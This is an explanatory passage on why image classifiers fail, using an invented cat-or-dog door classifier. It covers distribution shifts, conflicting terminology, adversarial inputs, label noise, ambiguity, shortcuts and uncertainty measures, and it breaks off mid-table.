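| Algorithm | Simple rule, denser training data | Simple rule, sparser training data | Complex rule, denser training data | Complex rule, sparser training data |
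|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 95.6% | 90.6% | 62.0% |
| Random forest | 97.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 60.4% |
| Logistic regression | 96.5% | 96.8% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

The nearest-neighbours method classifies a point by a vote among the closest training points, which may be far away where training data are sparse. This matters little under the simple rule, because a distant neighbour is usually still on the same side of the boundary, but under the complex rule that neighbour may well lie in a different band.

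Logistic regression can only learn a flat boundary, so it does well under the simple rule in both regions. Under the complex rule it does no better than chance in either region, so the shift hardly changes its accuracy. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is robust.

The random forest did much better in two dimensions, where it lost at most about 2% of its accuracy in any experiment. The results come from synthetic data and default settings, so the exact figures will not carry over to photographs. But they show that covariate shift alone can ruin a good classifier, and that the damage depends on how complicated the true relation is in the regions the training data missed.

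Apart from sparse data, such failures can also happen because a model relies on features that go with the label only by coincidence, a cause Piratla emphasises. He retells an anecdote about a team that trained a program to recognise tanks in a forest. The program did well on held-out photographs but no better than chance in the field. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without on clear days, so the program had learned to recognise clouds.

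Even if the story isn't true, it shows how a change in the data can cause a failure. A photograph of a visible tank should be labelled "tank" in any weather, but the program used only brightness, and the relation between brightness and tanks changed after training. Testing on the held-out photographs could not reveal the program's reliance on brightness because they had the same relation between brightness and tanks as the training photographs.

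### Label shift and the meaning of a positive result

In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the members of each class look the same as before. A classifier therefore makes mistakes on each class at the same rate, but the probability that a given prediction is correct changes.

Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a program that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays and has to work in both summer, when the disease is rare, and winter, when it is common. Suppose the program detects 90% of pneumonia cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy patients (its specificity), and that 30% of patients have pneumonia in winter and 3% in summer. These figures are invented. For every 1,000 patients:

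| | Winter (30% ill) | Summer (3% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a positive result | 270 | 27 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 70 | 97 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 270 of 340, or 79% | 27 of 124, or 22% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

The positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, falls from 79% to 22%, although the program treats every X-ray exactly as before. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would miss this drop, because accuracy is 90% in both seasons. In summer, a program that called everybody healthy would be 97% accurate.

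The same calculation can correct for the shift. A positive result is nine times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by nine. In winter the odds go from 30:70 to 270:70, and in summer from 3:97 to 27:97. A doctor who knows the new prevalence can therefore work out what a positive result means without retraining. A doctor who doesn't know it and uses winter figures in summer will trust positive results too much, while using summer figures in winter has the opposite effect.

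All of this assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed. According to Mohseni and colleagues, label shift is mostly a concern where the label causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. But winter could also bring more severe cases, or other infections that cause similar shadows. Sensitivity and specificity would then change too, so correcting for prevalence would not be enough.

Mohseni and colleagues also describe a version of label shift that engineers create. In many training sets, a few classes have most of the examples and the rest have very few, while the test set has equal numbers of each. A classifier that has learned to favour the common classes will do worse on the test set, even if the test images of each class look like the training images.

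### Concept shift

Concept shift can turn a correct output into a failure without any change to the input or the model. If doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for a diagnosis, a patient with the same reading can get a different label, and a model that learned the old threshold is now wrong about that patient. Hodge and colleagues describe cases like this, in which new knowledge changes the definition of a label.

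The world can also change while the definitions stay the same. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. These are probably two different shifts. A warmer climate changes the inputs, while rooftop solar panels change the relation between the inputs and demand, because the same hour and weather now go with lower demand on the grid.

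At the cat door, photographs of the newly adopted dog may look just like last year's photographs of a neighbour's dog. The classifier will still output "dog", and the door will stay shut. Testing on the old photographs would not have revealed the problem, because "dog" was the right output when the engineers collected them.

### One name for several shifts

The formulas for covariate, label and concept shift don't make clear where new classes belong. When foxes arrive, P(Y) changes as in label shift, because the probability of "fox" rises from zero while cats and dogs look the same as before. But P(Y|X) also changes, as in concept shift, because a blurry picture of a reddish animal that would almost certainly have been a dog during training is now quite likely to be a fox. For pictures unlike anything in the training data, P(Y|X) was undefined before, so we can't say whether it has changed.

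Recent papers classify the appearance of new classes under different types of data change, and their terms have diverged as a result. The table gives the name each paper uses for each change. A dash means the paper has no separate name for that change.

| Paper | Inputs change, labels stay right | Class proportions change | Right label changes | New classes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piratla | Covariate or domain shift | Label shift | Concept shift | – |
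| Bayram and Ahmed | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept drift, if the inputs change too | – |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Covariate shift | Label distribution shift or prior probability shift | – | Out-of-distribution samples |
| *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Covariate shift | – | – | Semantic or label shift |
| Hodge and colleagues | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
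| Tamang and colleagues | Covariate shift | – | Concept or semantic shift | Concept or semantic shift |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Distribution shift | – | – | Unseen categories |

"Label shift" is probably the most misleading of these names. Hodge and colleagues use it on the same page for both a change in class proportions and the appearance of a new class. Their formula is the usual one for changed proportions, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) doesn't, but their picture shows a third class beside the original two. These two problems need different remedies. Suppose the owner of the cat door installs a correction for changed proportions, and then foxes arrive. If the classifier labels most of the foxes as dogs, the correction will raise its estimate of how common dogs are and make the classifier even more likely to answer "dog".

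"Semantic shift" has nearly opposite meanings in different papers. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* it means the arrival of new classes. Mukhoti and colleagues use it for changes that don't change the label, and one of the test sets they cite for it has altered backgrounds. A dog on an unusual background would be semantic shift in their sense but not in the first. Hodge and colleagues use it for label shift and concept shift together, but they list a change in the camera's angle as one cause, which would count as covariate shift in most of the other papers.

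Piratla's thesis uses "domain shift" as a synonym for covariate shift, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists it as one of several examples of covariate shift, and Mohseni and colleagues use it for any difference between the training and test distributions. Bayram and Ahmed use "concept drift" inconsistently within a single paper. They define it as a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X), but say that their experiments, which keep P(Y|X) fixed throughout, simulate "local" and "global" concept drift.

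In 2012, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to unify these terms in *A Unifying View on Dataset Shift in Classification*. Tamang and colleagues say they adhere to that paper's "official definition" of distribution shift and build on it, but they define only two shifts. Their covariate shift has the usual formula. They define semantic shift as any change in P(Y|X), which is close to what Piratla calls concept shift, but their example is a cat-or-dog classifier that sees a fox. Neither category is specifically for changed proportions, so the summer and winter X-rays are hard to classify.

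So the 2012 paper has not produced a shared vocabulary, even though researchers still cite it. The seven papers agree most on covariate shift, for which six use the same name and all use essentially the same condition. They agree least on new classes, possibly because the older list of shifts, which Bayram and Ahmed repeat, includes covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept drift but not new classes. People who work on detecting unknown objects needed a name for their problem and used one that already had a meaning.

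### What can unlabelled photographs reveal?

A deployed system normally receives inputs without labels. It can detect a change in P(X), but several kinds of shift can produce the same change. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), so a change in the inputs alone doesn't show whether the class proportions have changed.

The toy collection makes the problem concrete. Half of its photographs showed cats, and 60% of the cats but only 20% of the dogs were indoors. A classifier that sees only the setting does best to answer "cat" indoors and "dog" outdoors, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the share of indoor photographs in a new, unlabelled batch is 56% instead of 40%. At least three explanations fit this figure exactly:

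| Explanation | Share of cats | Most likely animal outdoors | Accuracy of the old classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: people take more photographs indoors, with the same mix of animals in each setting | 57% | Dog | 71% |
| Label shift: cats have become much more common | 90% | Cat | 62% |
| New-class shift: 27% of the photographs show hamsters, always indoors | 37% | Dog | 51% |

Under the first explanation, the classifier is slightly more accurate than before and needs no changes. Under the second, it should change its answer for outdoor photographs. Under the third, it is wrong about every hamster, and adjusting its two labels won't help.

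The unlabelled photographs are more informative if someone already knows which kind of shift has occurred. For example, if it is label shift, cats must make up 90% of the new batch, because no other mixture of the old cats and dogs would be 56% indoors. Unlabelled photographs can also rule out some explanations. If 80% of the new batch were indoors, label shift alone could not be responsible, since even a batch of only cats would be 60% indoors. Covariate shift is much harder to rule out, because its definition allows P(X) to change in any way. Pure concept shift can't be detected from unlabelled photographs, because it doesn't change P(X).

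Whole photographs contain far more information than the setting, and a hamster doesn't look much like a cat, but less obvious cases are still difficult. Suppose the camera starts to record slender, reddish animals with pointed ears. They could be a new breed of dog, which would be covariate shift, and the classifier should learn to call them dogs, or they could be foxes, which belong to a new class. A detector can flag the pictures as unfamiliar, but telling the two cases apart requires the correct labels, which the pictures don't have.

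Tamang and colleagues doubt that handling each shift separately is enough, because a self-driving car may encounter bad weather and unfamiliar road signs on the same trip.

The most direct way to tell these causes apart is to label a small sample. In the toy example, about 16 of 20 outdoor photographs would show cats if label shift was the cause, and about 7 would under either of the other explanations. Labelling 20 indoor photographs would then distinguish between those two, because nearly half of the indoor photographs would show hamsters if a new class had appeared.

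## Which failures come from attackers, labels, ambiguous inputs or the model itself?

Three of the classifier's seven failures can happen without any change in the pets, the weather or the camera: the cat image that an attacker altered (6), the cat beside a dog (5) and the ordinary dog (7). The list leaves out cases that only look like failures because the label in the test data is wrong and the classifier's output is right. Different groups of researchers study these causes, and they disagree about which ones to call out-of-distribution.

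### Adversarial inputs

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's scores for an image x move away from the right label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image instead, so as to make the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x̂, y) over x̂, subject to d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Here x̂ is the altered image, d measures its distance from the original, and ε, the attacker's budget, is the largest distance allowed. The constraint is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the output "dog" would be correct. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image slightly in a direction that raises the loss, and moves it back within the budget whenever it goes over.

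In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) ran this attack on two ImageNet classifiers, changing each colour value by at most 0.05 on what is usually a scale from 0 to 1. When they computed the alterations against one of the classifiers, a vision transformer, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 0.4%. When they computed them against the other network, the transformer still got 77.1% of the images right. An altered image therefore works mainly against the model it was made for, which fits the engineers' view that an attack needs a vulnerability to exploit.

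#### Are they out-of-distribution?

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists adversarial inputs under covariate shift and counts defence against them as a use of sensory anomaly detection. Guille-Escuret and colleagues include attacks in their OOD benchmark, but remark that researchers rarely call them OOD. Mohseni and colleagues separate adversarial error from distributional error. They point out that engineering guidelines also separate safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which someone deliberately exploits a weakness. The 2025 thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* also lists adversarial perturbations and out-of-distribution data as separate sources of overconfident predictions.

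Intent is one reason to keep attacks separate, but probably a better reason is that an attacker's distribution depends on the classifier. After the engineers retrain the classifier, the attacker can compute new alterations, so a fixed collection of attacked images can go out of date. A collection of dark photographs doesn't go out of date in this way, because darker evenings produce the same distribution of photographs whichever classifier the owner of the cat door installs.

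A narrower dispute is whether each altered image lies outside the region that natural images occupy. Researchers call this region the data manifold and picture it as a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, networks learn to classify images on this surface and do badly on images just off it.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) supports the hypothesis with EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which some background pixels never vary. An attack that changes those pixels produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. Ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the nearest point on the manifold to each attacked image was almost always the original test image.

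But attacks can also succeed without leaving the manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), the classes lie on concentric spheres, so an input's distance from the centre determines its class. The attack raised the loss while holding that distance fixed, so the altered inputs kept their correct labels and stayed within the support of the data, but the model still misclassified some of them. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

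*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) helps explain why ordinary attacks usually move inputs off the data manifold. Its off-manifold changes were much smaller than its on-manifold ones, so an attacker limited to small changes will tend to find the off-manifold kind. In a picture of a plane, the off-manifold attack added faint noise, while the on-manifold attack coloured the plane and shortened its wings until it began to look like a bird.

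An input can therefore be adversarial without being off the manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold for photographs, so experiments on real images depend on an approximation.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) argues that adversarial inputs clearly come from a different distribution, because models make far more errors on them, but adds that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images. The error rate is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a collection of only the pet photographs that the classifier gets wrong would also have a much higher error rate, even though every picture in it would be an ordinary, unaltered photograph.

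### Wrong labels in the training data

Researchers usually describe label noise with a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example with true label i is labeled j. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes three cases. In symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. In asymmetric noise, the probabilities depend on the true class. In instance-dependent noise, they also depend on the input, so each input has its own matrix.

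The invented figures below assume equal numbers of cats and dogs, with one photograph in five blurred. Each kind of noise makes 10% of the labels wrong overall.

| Kind of noise | Cats labelled "dog" | Dogs labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Random (symmetric) | 10% | 10% |
| Class-dependent (asymmetric) | 2% | 18% |
| Input-dependent, sharp photographs | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Input-dependent, blurred photographs | 40% | 40% |

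The last two rows average to exactly the first row. Someone who estimated a single matrix for the whole collection would conclude that the noise was random, even though most of the wrong labels are on blurred pictures.

Random label noise is easy to simulate, but human labeling mistakes usually follow a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of people labeling a truck as an automobile because the image has low resolution, and *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels* (2021) simulates such confusions by changing "cat" to "dog". The noise rate can also be ambiguous. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) notes two versions of symmetric noise, one in which the randomly chosen label may be the true one and one in which it may not. With two classes, "20% noise" makes 10% of the labels wrong in the first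 version and 20% in the second.

Methods for training on noisy labels still struggle with realistic noise. Ma, Hou and colleagues tested ten of them on seven medical image datasets in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025). Performance fell substantially when the noise was heavy or came from real clinical labelling. To create noise that depended on the input, they trained a classifier on clean data and chose wrong labels based on the scores it gave the wrong classes, so a mislabelled image was most likely to get the label of a disease it resembled.

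#### Images with no right label on the list

A transition matrix assumes that the true label is one of the dataset's labels. A wrong label is closed-set when this holds, like "table" on a picture of a chair in a furniture dataset. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced the term "open-set noisy label" for a label on an image whose true class is not in the dataset's label set. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the example of a chair labelled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds. Methods that try to correct labels can fail on these images because none of the available labels is right.

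Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, call closed-set noise in-distribution and open-set noise out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a web search for "cat" returns a dog and a leopard, and the dataset has a "dog" class but no "leopard" class. The dog is in-distribution and the leopard is OOD, so their method relabels the dog and discards the leopard.

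This usage follows the rule about classes, but it conflicts with the definition of OOD as "different from the training data", because the leopard is in the training data. It also suggests another possible reason why the cat-or-dog classifier calls the fox (3) a dog. If the training set included a few foxes labelled "dog", the classifier is giving the answer it learned from them.

#### An experiment on training labels

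If a model improves when it is retrained on better labels, the old labels caused some of its errors. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested this on the task of deciding which meaning of a word is intended, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They used recent language models to relabel a standard training collection, then retrained three older systems on it. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Since the systems' designs had not changed, the old labels must have been lowering their scores.

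### Wrong labels in the test data

A wrong label in the training data can cause a failure, but a wrong label in the test data can only make a correct output look like a failure or hide a real one. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is right about 95% of photographs, and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. Out of 1,000 photographs:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | 855 counted as correct | 95 counted as failures |
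| **Output wrong** | 45 counted as failures | 5 counted as correct |

The classifier appears to be right 860 times, or 86% of the time. Of its 140 apparent failures, 95 are not failures. The five photographs in the last cell count as correct because, with only two labels, a wrong output always matches a wrong label.

A classifier with true accuracy a has an apparent accuracy of 0.1 + 0.8a under this noise. A perfect classifier would score 90%, and two classifiers that differ by one point would appear to differ by 0.8 points. Knowing the noise rate is enough to recover a only if the wrong labels are independent of the classifier's mistakes. A classifier with 95% true accuracy could have an apparent accuracy as high as 95% if it and people find the same blurred photographs difficult, but would score 85% if it makes all its mistakes on correctly labelled photographs.

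*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. Despite its title, it found that removing or correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked. Label errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent failures. In the 2026 study by Philippov and colleagues, the best language models scored about 95% after professional dictionary writers corrected 211 test labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. The top three model families were statistically indistinguishable.

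In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked parts of fifteen older benchmarks for language models. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model answered differently from the official solution. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from what they call label noise. But some failures were real, and on most of the tasks, none of the models they tested, all available by January 2025, got everything right. For instance, most of the models failed a simple question about what was full of ink after someone had stirred coffee with a pen.

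Their "label noise" includes both wrong answers and badly constructed questions. In the fourteen benchmarks without images, they corrected 26 answers but removed 310 questions for being ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed. Relabeling would therefore not have fixed most of the noise. These counts are minimums, since the check misses any bad question on which all the models agreed with the official answer.

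An annotator who sees only one social-media post might reasonably choose a label that the writer's other posts show to be wrong. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled posts with that extra context. When three language models judged whether a writer supported or opposed something, they scored between 61.5% and 64.8% on the original labels and much higher on the new ones.

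### Ambiguous inputs

An input can be ambiguous because the classes overlap. In the earlier toy example, the two classes are bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1. If they are equally common, the best possible rule is to choose the second class whenever the input is above zero. That rule is wrong about 16% of the time. More training data cannot improve on it, because an input of 0.2 can come from either class. A photo of a cat so blurred that it could be a dog (1) presents the same problem.

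Whether two classes overlap depends on what the system measures. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) shows two classes that overlap on one feature but no longer overlap when a second is added. At the cat door, a scale could distinguish some animals that look alike on camera.

How hard an input is to label also depends on how finely the labels separate meanings. When Philippov and colleagues asked three dictionary writers to review difficult items independently, the writers' agreement was only 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Merging closely related meanings raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy with each of the four lists of meanings used, so some of the difficulty came from the lists rather than the sentences.

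The cat beside a dog (5) is different because the photograph shows both animals clearly, but the classifier can give only one label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues use the same example and consider either answer wrong. They add that a program for detecting dangerous objects could label an image of a knife and a hat as "hat" and pass it as safe. Allowing several labels for each image would help here, but a sharper camera wouldn't.

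One test set contains 2,000 photographs, each showing at least two ImageNet classes. These photographs came from a different collection, so a detector might have responded to the change of source. A control set came from the same collection, but each of its photographs shows only one of the selected classes. Detectors performed near chance on the control set, so they must have responded to the first set mainly because its photographs show several classes.

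They call such images a type of distribution shift, and to their knowledge nobody had studied it in OOD detection before. Calling them a shift makes sense if training images nearly always show one class. But the invented training set and ImageNet both contain some images with several valid labels, so an image can be ambiguous without any distribution shift.

An attack can also exploit ambiguity. According to *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), on-manifold adversarial inputs lie near the boundaries between classes and cannot be avoided entirely, because no classifier can remove the errors caused by overlap between classes.

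### Causes in the model

The ordinary dog (7) is clear, correctly labelled and unaltered, so the fault is presumably in what the classifier learned. It may have seen too few similar dogs. Suppose one pet photograph in 10,000 shows a hairless dog. A training set of 20,000 will contain two on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. If the classifier later mistakes a hairless dog for a cat, Mohseni and colleagues would call this generalisation error, because the training and test data come from the same distribution. Someone who defines OOD by gaps in the training data could instead call the dog OOD.

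#### Spurious cues

A classifier can also learn a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason, as in the story about tanks and cloudy days. Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). One of their examples is a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the hospital was a useful clue, but the program did badly on scans from new hospitals.

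Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. In their usage, OOD data reveal a fault the model already had. That fault can also cause failures on ordinary data. If most cats in the training photographs are indoors, a classifier that relies on the background may call a dog on a sofa a cat, even though the training photographs include some dogs on sofas.

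#### Several solutions that fit equally well

Even when the training data don't favour a wrong rule, they may not single out the right one. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained image classifiers, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed considerably more on some kinds of corrupted image.

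For example, one version of the cat-or-dog classifier might rely on ears and another on fur. If both cues work in nearly all the test photographs, the builders have no reason to prefer either version. But the first version fails on a cat whose hat covers its ears, and the second fails on a hairless cat. Which failure occurs depends on the random seed, which nobody chose with either failure in mind.

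D'Amour and colleagues used "underspecification" to mean that the training procedure leaves the choice of model open. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, later used it for a conversation in which the user has not given a language model all the necessary information.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often try to sort these causes by two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that "aleatoric" comes from the Latin for dice and refers to randomness that presumably nobody can reduce, while "epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge. In the usual account, overlapping classes cause aleatoric uncertainty, and too little training data causes epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove.

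A popular way to measure them uses several plausible models, such as networks trained with different seeds. It relies on entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and one bit for an even choice between two labels. The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their separate predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference, which reflects how much the models disagree, is the epistemic part. The table applies this to two invented networks:

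| Input | Network A: chance of "cat" | Network B: chance of "cat" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Dog of an unfamiliar breed | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Fox | 1% | 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two rows match the usual account. In the third, both networks assign a probability close to 1 to the fox being a dog, so both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero even though the output is wrong.

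#### Do the two words have fixed meanings?

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. They consider a case like the second row, in which the data have ruled out all but two models, and those two give opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. A third school measures how far the input is from the training data, a distance the table doesn't show.

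Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. One school calls this error aleatoric because more data cannot reduce it, while another disagrees because a curved model could reduce it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for all the quantities that researchers want to discuss. It recommends starting with the decision the system has to make and the loss from each mistake. Uncertainty is then the expected loss from the best available decision, and the reducible part is how much new data would lower that loss.

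*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. In the proof's main example, every training input is 0, and its label is a coin flip. The label for the input 1 equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so anyone predicting that label has exactly one bit of uncertainty. Under the usual measure, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. But even a million more training examples at 0 would provide no information about the hidden bit, although a single example at 1 would reveal it.

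Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that requires data from elsewhere. If the cat door's classifier learned only from daytime photographs, another 100,000 of them may not show what a cat looks like in infrared, but a few taken at night could. The example with no training inputs at 1 is extreme. If even a small share η of the training inputs were at 1, the uncertainty would eventually disappear, though only after on the order of 1/η examples.

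Young also shows that disagreement between separately trained networks can reflect the training procedure rather than the true epistemic uncertainty. In some settings the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays positive, and in others it depends on how widely the networks' random starting values vary. Agreement among separately trained networks is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

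Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replies that a high correlation alone doesn't prove the estimates are confused, because the same inputs may really be high in both kinds of uncertainty. A better test is whether the estimate of one kind stays the same when only the other changes. Using a measure of this sort, the paper found that the two can be confused. A pretrained network's epistemic estimates had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.312 for a network trained from scratch.

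Such tests require data whose true uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) released 13 partly artificial datasets for this purpose in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They too report that neither word has a universally accepted definition.

"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" are poor substitutes for the names of causes when classifying failures. A name such as "wrong training labels" is more useful because it identifies what to check. *Deep Learning with Label Noise* (2022), for example, assigns uniform label noise to aleatoric uncertainty and class-dependent noise to both kinds. The owner of a training set could remove either type of noise by checking the labels, so "irreducible", the usual description of aleatoric uncertainty, hardly fits.

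### When one failure has several causes

Suppose the ordinary dog (7) is white, fluffy and lying on a sofa. The training set contains a batch of fluffy white dogs labelled "cat", and most of its indoor photographs show cats. Both facts push the classifier towards "cat", and perhaps neither would have been enough alone. The output doesn't reveal how much each contributed, and neither does a confidence score. To find out, someone has to change one suspected cause while keeping the others fixed:

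| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test label | Several people label the photograph again without seeing the output | They agree with the classifier |
| Ambiguous input | The same people may also choose "both" or "cannot tell" | They disagree or choose one of these answers |
| Attack | Replace the image with the unaltered original | The output becomes right |
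| Wrong training labels | Correct the labels and retrain | The output becomes right |
| Too little data | Add correctly labelled photographs of similar dogs and retrain | The output becomes right |
| Spurious cue | Put the same dog on a different background | The output becomes right |
| Underspecification | Retrain with other seeds | Some versions are right and others are wrong |

The checks for a wrong test label and an ambiguous input come first, because the other results mean little if nobody knows the right answer. Even then, testing one change at a time can mislead, because a single change can affect several things. For instance, adding correctly labelled white dogs also reduces the share of wrong labels and may add more dogs on sofas.

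A better experiment trains the classifier under every combination of two suspected causes. The invented figures below are the shares of fluffy white dogs on sofas that each version calls cats:

| | Original mix of backgrounds | Cats and dogs equally often indoors |
|---|---|---|
| **Original labels** | 60% | 25% |
| **Corrected labels** | 20% | 5% |

Correcting the labels removes 40 percentage points of error with the original backgrounds but only 20 with balanced ones, so the share of the error attributed to the labels depends on whether someone has already fixed the backgrounds. In a real comparison of this type, Philippov and colleagues found that better labels and a newer model design contributed about equally, and that the gains combined.

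The experimenter should keep the number of training photographs the same in all four cells and train several networks with different seeds in each. Otherwise, a difference between two cells might come only from the seed.

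## Which failures does each research literature test, and do its methods detect the others?

At least nine research fields study the failures described so far, and most test their methods on only one or two causes. The table gives each field's usual test and the inputs to the cat-or-dog classifier that most closely match it.

| Field | What its methods try to do | Causes it normally tests | Closest invented inputs |
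|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Give wrong outputs lower confidence than right ones | Errors on ordinary test data | Ordinary dog (7) |
| Selective classification | Decline to answer when an error is likely | Errors on ordinary test data | Ordinary dog (7) |
| Uncertainty estimation | Attach meaningful probabilities to outputs | Errors on ordinary test data, occasionally corruption | Ordinary dog (7), sometimes blurred cat (1) |
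| OOD detection | Flag inputs from another source | New classes | Fox (3), airplane (4) |
| Open-set recognition | Classify known classes and reject others | New classes, usually from the same dataset | Fox (3) |
| Anomaly detection | Flag departures from normal data, often without any classifier | Defects, rare events, new classes | Fox (3), airplane (4) |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep the output right under attack | Attacks | Altered cat (6) |
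| Domain generalisation | Keep the output right in new settings | New domains, corruption, unseen subgroups | Blurred cat (1), unfamiliar breed (2) |
| Label-noise learning | Learn well from partly wrong labels | Wrong training labels | Ordinary dog (7), if bad labels caused the error |

Jaeger and colleagues document how researchers usually test methods for misclassification detection, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and OOD detection. The other rows are rougher generalisations from individual studies, and most fields have exceptions. For instance, one study tested uncertainty estimates on corrupted images, and another tested selective question answering on questions from a new domain.

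Researchers in adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and label-noise learning mostly try to prevent failures, while the other fields try to detect them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that detection can be easier, because a system can raise a warning without knowing the right answer. Detection is also the only option for the fox, since neither label is right. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that prevention researchers had built many benchmarks of corrupted images, new hospitals and unseen breeds, but detection researchers hardly used them.

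### How to score a detector

The usual score for a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector ranks a random input it should accept above a random input it should reject. The curve shows what share of each group the detector accepts at every possible threshold. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the groups in the wrong order.

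AUROC depends on which two groups the researcher compares. OOD detection compares inputs from two sources, while misclassification detection compares right and wrong outputs. A detector might give low confidence to the fox and the airplane and the same high confidence to the other six invented inputs. If only new classes count as OOD, its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. But seven of the eight outputs are wrong, counting the cat beside a dog (5), and the detector separates only two of those seven from the single right output. With each tie counted as half, its AUROC for detecting errors is 4.5/7, or 0.64.

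Jaeger and colleagues object that many OOD papers set out to detect a classifier's errors but measure only how well a method recognises which source an input came from. A detector scores higher on that measure if it gives high confidence to the ordinary dog, even though the classifier misclassified it.

They recommend a different score, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. The invented example below has five predictions, listed from most to least confident. Each row shows the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it.

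| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
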